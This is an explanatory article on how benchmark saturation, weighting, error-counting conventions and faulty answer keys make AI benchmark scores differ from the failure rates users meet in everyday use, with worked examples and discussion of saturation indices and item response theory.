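# Benchmark saturation and how often AI models fail in everyday use

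## What a benchmark score measures and what a user meets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the programs that generate replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. As these models improve, the best ones score near a benchmark's ceiling, too close together to rank reliably. Researchers call this saturation, and some track it with a saturation index. People who use the same models every day still get wrong answers. It is hard to infer how often from a benchmark score, because users ask different questions from those in the benchmark and count failures differently.

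In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus recounts how benchmark results have affected funding for AI. In 1987, the US military's research agency ran a speech benchmark on which the AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and the result helped dry up funding for the field. Funding returned after a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. Pavlus likens benchmarks to standardized tests. Like an exam, a benchmark can rank models well and still give little idea of how many mistakes each will make in everyday use.

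### From answers to a percentage

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some ability. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning the model's answer must equal the one in the answer key. A model that matches the key on 460 of 500 such items scores 92%. Exact match is by far the most common metric, and 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks use it at least in part. When answers are too free-form for exact match, people may rate them, or a second language model, called a model grader, may label them right or wrong.

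A benchmark score is usually an unweighted average over all items. Subtracting it from 100 gives the share of items without a right answer, which includes those the model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* divides responses into right answers, errors and abstentions, and observes that most scoreboards rank models on right answers alone, so a model that guesses ends up ahead of one that declines when it is unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the items, and the older o4-mini to 1%. More than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's lost points were therefore abstentions, while almost all of o4-mini's were hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

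An average can also hide how the failures are spread. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes a group of models that scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results on any single table question were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, but they varied more on the logic questions. Someone who asks again after a bad answer would therefore have a better chance of getting a good one on a logic question than on a table question.

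A benchmark score also depends on which items are in the test. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, the score on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Even a perfect estimate would cover only questions like those in the benchmark, which are seldom a random sample of what people ask. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Their example is a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, where the question writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success would not predict success with larger numbers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues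 that designers deliberately choose items with checkable answers and a spread of difficulty, and end up with a set close to the upper part of the difficulty range.

### The same failures under different weights

The everyday error rate is the share of replies, claims or tasks in ordinary use that fail. It is a weighted sum. For each type of task, take its share of use, *w*, and the model's failure rate on it, *f*, then multiply and add:

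everyday error rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. A benchmark score comes from the same failure rates with other weights, namely the proportions in which the designers happened to include each type of task.

These invented figures show how much a benchmark score can differ from a user's experience. Suppose 80% of requests are simple and the model fails 1% of them, 15% are moderate and it fails 8%, and 5% are hard and it fails 40%. Suppose a new version halves the failures on hard requests and changes nothing else.

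| Type of request | Share of use | Failure rate, old model | Errors per 100 requests, old | Failure rate, new model | Errors per 100 requests, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 1% | 0.8 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 15% | 8% | 1.2 | 8% | 1.2 |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | | 4.0 | | 3.0 |

The old model gets 4% of everyday requests wrong. It scores 60% on an exam of only hard requests and about 84% on an exam with equal numbers of each type. Only the mix of requests changes between these figures. The new version raises the hard-exam score from 60% to 80%, a headline result, but lowers the everyday error rate only from 4% to 3%, which is one fewer error per hundred requests.

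The hard exam also doesn't test most of what the user does. If the new version's failure rate on simple requests had risen from 1% to 3%, its exam score would still have risen to 80%, but its everyday failure rate would have increased to 4.6%. The mix of requests can also change, because people who find that a model can now handle hard work may give it more. If hard requests grew from 5% to 15% of use, replacing simple ones, the improved model would fail 4.9% of the time, more than its predecessor did on the old mix.

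The mix of tasks people bring to a model varies between users and over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and computer programming 4.2%. A programmer's own mix would be very different. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which follows the mix up to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI expects this to underrepresent business and technical uses. A model's everyday error rate therefore applies only to a given population of users at a given time. Calculating it requires a failure rate for each topic as well as the topic's share of use.

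Hard exams make a model look worse than its users find it, but a benchmark can also make a model look better. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives an economist's account of why a model can do well on one request and badly on a similar one. He illustrates it with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and sagging spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that weights every region of the task space equally gives too little weight to the wide regions where the model knows little. In Gans's baseline case, the average error that users experience is twice the benchmark's. His remedy is the weighted sum above, which multiplies each domain's score by that domain's share of actual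 use.

The doubling depends on requests being spread evenly across the whole range of tasks. The effect shrinks and may reverse if people mostly ask for things that models handle well, either because those are what people commonly want or because they have learned to avoid the rest. The theory can't settle which way a given benchmark errs without data on use.

As tests become saturated, developers tend to replace them with ones that are less representative of everyday use. OpenAI explains in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an update to its models, that its earlier tests for disallowed content had become relatively saturated and that it had introduced harder ones, built around cases that existing models handled badly. It adds that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with released models. After such a change, the published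 failure rate can rise even in a year when users meet fewer failures.

### Per claim, per reply, per conversation, per day

A model's error rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it is measured per claim, reply, conversation or day. For example, a model might get 1% of its factual claims wrong, make ten claims per reply and give four replies per conversation. If errors are independent and a user has three conversations a day, about 10% of replies, 33% of conversations and 70% of that user's days will include at least one error.

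The arithmetic behind this is short. If each reply has a chance *p* of containing an error, it has a chance 1 − p of being sound, and *n* replies are all sound with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one error is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 5% chance of containing an error, twenty replies will contain at least one error 64% of the time. Many people reach twenty replies within a week. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. At the invented 4% error rate from the table, the average user would get about one faulty reply a week, and the service would produce about 720 million. This is one reason a user can truthfully say that a chatbot "keeps getting things wrong" even if its maker correctly reports that it is right 96% of the time.

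Small gains near the top of a scale matter more than they appear to. A move from 95% to 98% cuts errors from five per hundred to two, a 60% reduction, and lowers the chance of meeting at least one error in twenty replies from 64% to 33%. The same three-point gain from 50% to 53% would remove only 6% of the errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on tasks that need many steps in a row, extends the point by starting from a model that gets each step right with a fixed chance *p* and never corrects itself, so its chance of completing *t* steps is pᵗ. At 95% per step, such a model has at least an even chance of finishing a run of up to 13 steps. At 98%, the limit rises to 34 steps.

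All of this assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the power formula only as a baseline: at 99% accuracy per step, it gives less than an even chance of an error-free run by step 69, but a model that recovers from mistakes does better, and dependence between steps can make the true chance much higher or lower. An early mistake that stays in the conversation can make later replies less accurate. One user may ask about a subject the model knows badly and get five bad replies in an afternoon, while another gets none all month. Clustering of this kind changes how many people encounter errors, even if the average number per hundred replies stays the same.

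OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of errors in real conversations, shows that 12.7% of the model o3's claims were wrong and 22.0% of its replies contained at least one major error. Replies had about nine claims each, so if errors were independent, about 70% of replies would have contained at least one. Part of the gap must come from the 22.0% figure counting only major errors. Some of the rest is probably due to errors clustering in the same replies, though the chart doesn't show how much. The per-reply rate also depends on length, so if two models have the same error rate per claim, the one that writes longer replies will have more replies with an error.

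### Errors that occur, errors that people notice, errors that do harm

Users judge how often a model fails by the errors they notice, which may be a small part of the total. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations in which something went wrong, 79% contained no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% contained a visible sign, and 9% were mixed. In some of the conversations with no overt sign, the user accepted a confident wrong answer. In others, the model answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind, and neither mentioned it.

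A user may notice a mistake without showing any overt sign of it. Someone who spots an error and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who believed the answer. Most of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, which gave the user no occasion to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also put 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but that finding deserves little weight because no user ever saw the new replies. Even so, a company that relies on complaints to count its errors will miss a large share of them, perhaps most.

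A test built from user complaints overstates how often a model fails in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running the model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI expects the error rates on this test to be much higher than the true rates in production. The set includes only errors that somebody noticed, and they are far more common in it than in ordinary use.

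Whether an error causes harm is a separate question from whether anyone notices it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), covers reports that two OpenAI models hallucinated more than their predecessors. It classes the matter as a hazard, something that could plausibly lead to harm, because the reports described no harm that had already happened. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a medicine each count as one error, but whether either hurts anyone depends on the stakes and on whether somebody checks. Errors can also do harm without being noticed. A patient who never doubts a bad answer may be hurt far more than a programmer who sees code crash and loses a few minutes. The same model might therefore make an error in 4%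 of replies, one that users notice in 1%, and one that does damage in 0.01%, and each figure would be an honest answer to the question of how often the model fails.

Evidence about benchmark scores comes from leaderboard statistics, audits of answer keys, experiments on whether models have seen the test, and harder exams. Evidence about everyday errors comes from easy questions asked many times, informal trials, preference votes, samples of real conversations, and outside fact-checks, trials and surveys with users.

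## Leaderboard studies of how benchmarks stop separating models

Leaderboards, public tables that rank models by benchmark score, show saturation most directly. If one point separates first place from fifth, the order may be due to chance. Ott and colleagues (2022) described how scores on popular benchmarks usually climb soon after release and then flatten. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) credit that work with showing how common saturation is, but note that it neither quantified saturation nor examined its causes. They try to do both for 60 text benchmarks.

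The researchers started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. For each benchmark, they recorded the five best scores, its age and size, whether its answers are public, and other features that might affect saturation.

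### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when its top scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. In both cases, the benchmark has lost its discriminative power, the ability to separate models by more than its own measurement noise. Human performance is not part of the definition. Models can all outperform people and still differ reliably from one another, and good measurements of human performance are often missing.

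The distinction matters to users. Five models that score 99% on a sound test rarely fail that kind of question. Five models at 79% are just as hard to rank, but each fails about a fifth of the items, and switching between them would hardly help. Stagnation can also end. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which models' scores clustered below the ceiling until an advance in model design separated them.

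### How the saturation index works

The saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that measurement noise could produce. Write each score as a fraction, so that 95% becomes 0.95. The standard error of a score *s* is then

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), with n_eff = n^0.5

where *n* is the number of items. The textbook formula divides by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues take the square root, which treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the textbook formula the largest would have such tiny standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

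The two models' standard errors combine into one for the difference between them:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

Dividing the observed gap by this number gives the normalised range R, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If first and fifth place tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

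Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. The effective size is √1,000, or 31.6. The standard error of the difference is √((0.0475 + 0.0736)/31.6), or about 6.2 percentage points. The three-point gap is about half of that, so R is 0.48 and S is exp(−0.235), or 0.79. The benchmark counts as highly saturated.

### How much depends on one exponent

The result is very sensitive to the choice of a square root. With the ordinary standard error, where the exponent is 1 and n_eff is the full 1,000, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.1 points. R then rises to 2.7 and S falls to 0.0006, which indicates very low saturation for the same five models on the same test.

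Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks with their default exponent of 0.5. The last column here shows those cases recalculated with an exponent of 1.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, points | S, exponent 0.5 | S, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
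| Invented example | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.79 (high) | 0.0006 (very low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.0001 (very low) |

Every row changes category, but the order of the rows stays the same. Akhtar and colleagues found much the same across their sample of 60 benchmarks. Only 11 (18.3%) kept their category when the exponent went from 0.5 to 1, but the rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. Akhtar and colleagues find the stable order reassuring and add that most changes were between neighbouring categories, though MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each moved by three. The index can therefore support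 the claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but a count of saturated benchmarks is much less reliable because another reasonable formula would give a very different number.

The ordinary standard error may not be better. If five equally able models each took a test of separately drawn items, chance alone would put the best and worst about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. That gap corresponds to an S of 0.07, so with an exponent of 1, equally able models would usually land in the low category. The default exponent correctly puts them in the high or very high category, but it also puts some probably real differences there. The invented example has one such difference, a gap of 2.7 ordinary standard errors, which would occur among five equally able models only about one time in twenty.

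Neither version accounts for the fact that models on a leaderboard answer the same items. Some of the chance variation in their scores is therefore shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which makes real differences easier to detect than the formula implies. Differences in how the tests were run, also unaccounted for, make them harder to detect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that the randomness in a model's replies can move a score by one to three points between runs with identical prompts, and that different testing software can move it by more than five. A leaderboard that mixes results from several sources could therefore show the three-point gap in the example without any difference in ability. The inflated standard error roughly allows for this, but nobody has fitted it to such variation. Repeated runs under one set-up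 would resolve this uncertainty for a given benchmark.

### What the 60 benchmarks showed

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The scores came from leaderboards that included models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the count describes the field around the end of 2025. Some leaderboards were out of date even then, and developers choose which scores to publish.

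Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend is not statistically significant. The mean index was 0.51 for benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 0.52 for those between 24 and 60 months old, and 0.60 for older ones. The share with high or very high saturation rose from 42.9% in the youngest group to 54.5% in the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues still call age one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because it held up in a regression that also included test size, popularity, answer format and other features. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is fairly easy to get with so many features and only 60 benchmarks. The 42.9% share in the youngest group is harder to dispute than the age trend, and it suggests that a benchmark can lose its use for ranking within two years.

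The other consistent predictor was the number of items. Larger tests had lower saturation, as one would expect, since more items make smaller differences detectable. However, this finding partly follows from how the index is calculated. If the scores stay at 95% and 92% and only the size of the test changes, S is 0.93 with 100 items, 0.79 with 1,000, 0.48 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. A regression of S on test size would find a strong effect even if size had no influence on the scores. A fairer check would be to test whether the raw gap between first and fifth place is wider on large tests.

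Many benchmark designers keep their questions private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and their slides list the protective effect of private tests as a myth that the study disproves. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private tests became saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four did. Even that outcome would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the result is compatible with no protection and also with a good deal of it. Experiments on leaked test items provide better evidence because they compare the same model on seen and unseen questions.

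The comparison of answer formats rests on larger groups, with 28 benchmarks that have fixed answer choices and 31 that take free-form answers. The two groups were similar in age and saturation, so asking for free-form answers seems to do little to delay saturation. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9. A benchmark's citation count was no longer related to its saturation once the researchers took age into account. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated models after years of use. Age and authorship are hard to separate in this sample, so the result for expert-written tests is tentative.

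Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to write larger tests, refresh the questions regularly and report the uncertainty next to each score. Refreshing may not be enough, because in their own data LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to keep them out of training data, had the highest saturation of the five benchmarks in the table.

### Clustering below the ceiling

LiveBench also shows that the index doesn't match the definition of saturation. LiveBench's top scores were around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. Yet its index was 0.99, higher than the 0.92 of MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveBench's index can be this high because the researchers use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99% or 40%. The formula for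 S has no term for the room left above that score, so the index measures only whether the top models are alike. The 29 benchmarks with high values include both saturated and stagnated ones, which the index can't distinguish.

Distinguishing saturated benchmarks from ones where the top models share a real weakness would require a separate estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get given wrong answer keys and unreliable grading. If a fifth of LiveBench's answer keys were wrong, a score of 79% would be close to that ceiling and the benchmark would be saturated. The same score would point to a shared weakness if nearly all the keys were right.

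Tracking whether the best scores keep rising gives a partial answer. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy that only the best 2% of models exceed when given the same amount of computing in initial training. They fitted this boundary to one generation of open-weight models and checked it on the next. It barely moved on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on a set of hard mathematics problems, where better training methods were getting more out of the same computing.

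A boundary that stays stable for a few model generations isn't necessarily the highest score possible on the test. One of the four stable benchmarks was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the estimated boundary for a large training run (10²⁴ operations) was 42%. Akhtar and colleagues recorded a score of 87.7% for Grok 4 on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The comparison is loose because the questions and the amount of computing differ, but it still shows that the stable boundary was far below the limit of the test.

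### Why easy items stop helping

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains what happens to a test as the people or models that take it improve. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*. The chance of passing the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The curve is steepest at that point and flattens towards 0% and 100%, where even a large difference in ability barely changes the chance of passing.

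How much an item helps to pin down ability depends on the steepness of the curve and on the randomness of a single pass or fail. The steepness is aP(1 − P), and the variance of one result is P(1 − P). Squaring the steepness and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half, where it equals 0.25a². At a pass rate of 95% it is 0.0475a², so about five such items match one that the model passes half the time. At 99% it takes about 25. An item that nearly every model fails is as uninformative as one that nearly every model passes.

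Models are harder to separate near the ceiling, even though scores there are less noisy than scores in the middle. The noise falls because s(1 − s) shrinks as *s* approaches 1, but the steepness of the curve falls faster, so differences between models shrink more than the noise does. At a pass rate of 95%, the standard deviation of a result is 44% of its maximum, while the steepness is 19% of its maximum.

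Designers therefore have to trade sensitivity against range, as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. If all items have about the same difficulty, the test separates models near that level well but barely separates the rest. If difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of models, but few items suit any one of them, so its results are noisier. Adding items helps in both cases. Esposito and Zhang build the same idea into an economic model of benchmarks. As the best models improve, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones, and the cost of writing new ones rises faster than their difficulty because fewer experts can write them.

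Item response theory also helps explain why hard exams reveal so little about everyday errors. The most informative test for ranking a model is one where it fails half the items, so it would score about 50% no matter how rarely it failed its users.

### Composite indices

Each benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability, so one way to keep ranking them is to combine several benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Suppose one model was run on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another was run on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark put the two models on a common scale, and their other scores then show how much easier or harder the other two benchmarks are. With enough such overlaps, a statistical fit can estimate the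 ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at once, so it can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its level more sharply and saturates sooner.

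The ARC-AGI curve illustrates how little scores can differ near the top of a benchmark, even when the models differ in capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index values of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 162 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula gives them expected ARC-AGI scores of 98.7% and 97.0%, a difference of less than two points. Two models the same distance apart but centred on the benchmark's difficulty would score about 60% and 40%. The composite index avoids this problem by using harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

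Epoch AI also handles noise differently from Akhtar and colleagues, estimating each benchmark's noise level from how far the models' scores scatter around the fitted curve. The estimate reflects inconsistent testing as well as the number of items, and it does not require choosing an exponent. The result still depends on assuming that one number can describe a model's ability.

Even a composite index doesn't clearly separate the very best models. Epoch AI's data for the summer of 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% credible interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The overlap somewhat exaggerates the doubt about which model is ahead. Both intervals describe positions relative to the same two fixed models, so part of the uncertainty is shared and would cancel in a direct comparison. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026)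 gives the ability to make such comparisons as one reason for Epoch AI's current method. By October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) was reporting a tie for first place between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with another tie just below it.

A single overall score also hides differences that matter to particular users. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score but 167 in software engineering, so a programmer and a mathematician would rank the two models in opposite orders. A high position on the index also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group sets for its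 employees.

### Choosing items to suit the model

Item response theory can also make a single benchmark more efficient. In an adaptive test, the software estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the next item so that the model passes about half of them. Some computerised exams for people work this way. If all the items have the same slope, 100 items that the model passes half the time provide as much information as roughly 526 that it passes 95% of the time. A simpler approach is to choose a small, informative set of items once and give it to every model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe one such method, MetaBench, which keeps only 3% of the items from six benchmarks while preserving their overall conclusions.

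Their own study does something similar with whole benchmarks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for more than 90% of the variation in the complete parts of the score table. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's remaining scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That is accurate enough to place a new model roughly in the field, but too coarse for the top of a leaderboard, because an error of four points is larger than the gap between first and fifth place on MATH-500, LiveBench or LiveCodeBench.

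If the best models pass nearly every question in the pool, an adaptive test can't separate them, because they'll pass even the hardest questions it has. Adaptive tests and composite indices both need a supply of new, harder questions, and both can give misleading results if developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks in use. Epoch AI acknowledges that such training may lead it to overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers who release their models' weights train for benchmarks more aggressively.

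### When saturation is good news

Saturation makes models harder to rank, but it can be a good sign for users. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral. They argue that if a benchmark is well designed and measures a clearly defined ability, top models that converge near its ceiling may have mastered the task. Calculators, for example, would saturate any arithmetic test, and users would not need a harder one to rank them.

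A saturated benchmark can still measure how often models fail, even if it can't rank them. The best score on MATH-500, 99.2%, means four wrong answers out of 500, and the fifth-best, 98.2%, means nine. The difference between four and nine may be chance. The top five models all fail less than 2% of these problems. That result is solid, and probably more useful to a student than the ranking.

Mastery is harder to establish for tasks that people repeat very often. A model that passed all 500 items could still fail up to about 0.6% of similar problems, since a model with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every item. At that rate, it would give about 6,000 wrong answers across a million problems. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a model would need to answer about 30,000 items without an error, far more than most benchmarks contain.

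The argument also depends on the benchmark being sound, and many benchmarks are not. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answer keys and test items that had leaked into training data. Leaked items can raise a model's score to 99% on a task it hasn't mastered, and wrong answer keys can keep a model that makes no mistakes below 95%. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws to be the worst case, because people may wrongly believe it has settled a question about what models can do.

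## Audits of wrong answer keys and faulty grading

Reviewers audit a benchmark to find out whether a model's lost marks are the fault of the model, the question, the answer key or the grader. They first check that a question has one definite answer, then work that answer out and compare it with the key. If the key is right, they read the model's reply to see whether the grader judged it correctly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) follow this order and label each case a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error.

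Experts often disagree about hard questions, so careful auditors assign several reviewers to each question and send disputes to someone else. They then correct the answer keys, repair or drop the bad questions, and recompute the scores. Dropping a question takes less work than repairing it, but it means the old and new scores cover different sets of questions.

### How wrong keys set a ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's keys is wrong and a model answers a share *a* of the sound items correctly. On an item with a wrong key, the model gets the mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which happens with some chance *g*. Its expected score is

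score = (1 − e)a + eg

When answers are free-form, *g* is usually close to zero, because there are many ways to be wrong. A faultless model then scores 1 − e, so if 5% of the keys are wrong, the noise ceiling is 95%. If the grader also rejects 2% of the right answers to correctly keyed items, the ceiling drops to about 93%.

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, two models that are truly 99% and 97% accurate score about 94% and 92%. The models keep their ranking, and the gap between them shrinks only from 2 points to 1.9. But the second model makes three times as many real mistakes as the first, and this ratio, which matters more to a user, is lost when the apparent error rates are about 8% and 6%.

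The formula also implies that a model scoring 97% on this test is reproducing some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them in training.

### Why hard tests collect bad items

Designers who need a harder benchmark often keep only the questions that current models fail. But models also fail questions with wrong answer keys, so the filter keeps faulty questions along with hard ones. For example, if 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and models fail 10% of the sound questions and 95% of the faulty ones, the filter keeps 95 of the 950 sound questions and about 47 of the 50 faulty ones. A third of the new benchmark is then faulty. This share rises as models improve. If they fail only 2% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 19 of those and the same 47 faulty ones, so about 71% of the benchmark is faulty.

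In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how selecting images that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. About 11% of the original labels are wrong according to the relabelling that Guo treats as the main reference. Guo filtered the images with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, keeping only those that every classifier got wrong. Of the 1,892 images kept, 61% were mislabelled. By Guo's figures, the filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images and under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Only 11% of the 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a designer would be looking for.

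ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but Guo's audit found wrong labels on only about 10% of them, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. After the filtering, its designers had people pick out clear images of single objects, which probably removed many bad labels. They also limited the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 possible classes, and Guo found that filters with this limit collect fewer label errors.

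### Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, kept only questions that leading models had failed. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-searching AI agent and independent experts. About half of the official answers agreed with published research, about 29% conflicted with it, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. Besides the selection of questions that models had failed, The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* identifies limited review as a likely cause of the errors. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. FutureHouse released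 a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) revised their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, in response. Their own checks put the error rate at 18%. The two figures may differ partly because the checks used different standards, since an answer can conflict with a published paper and still have an expert's support. Even at an 18% error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would lose nearly a fifth of the marks.

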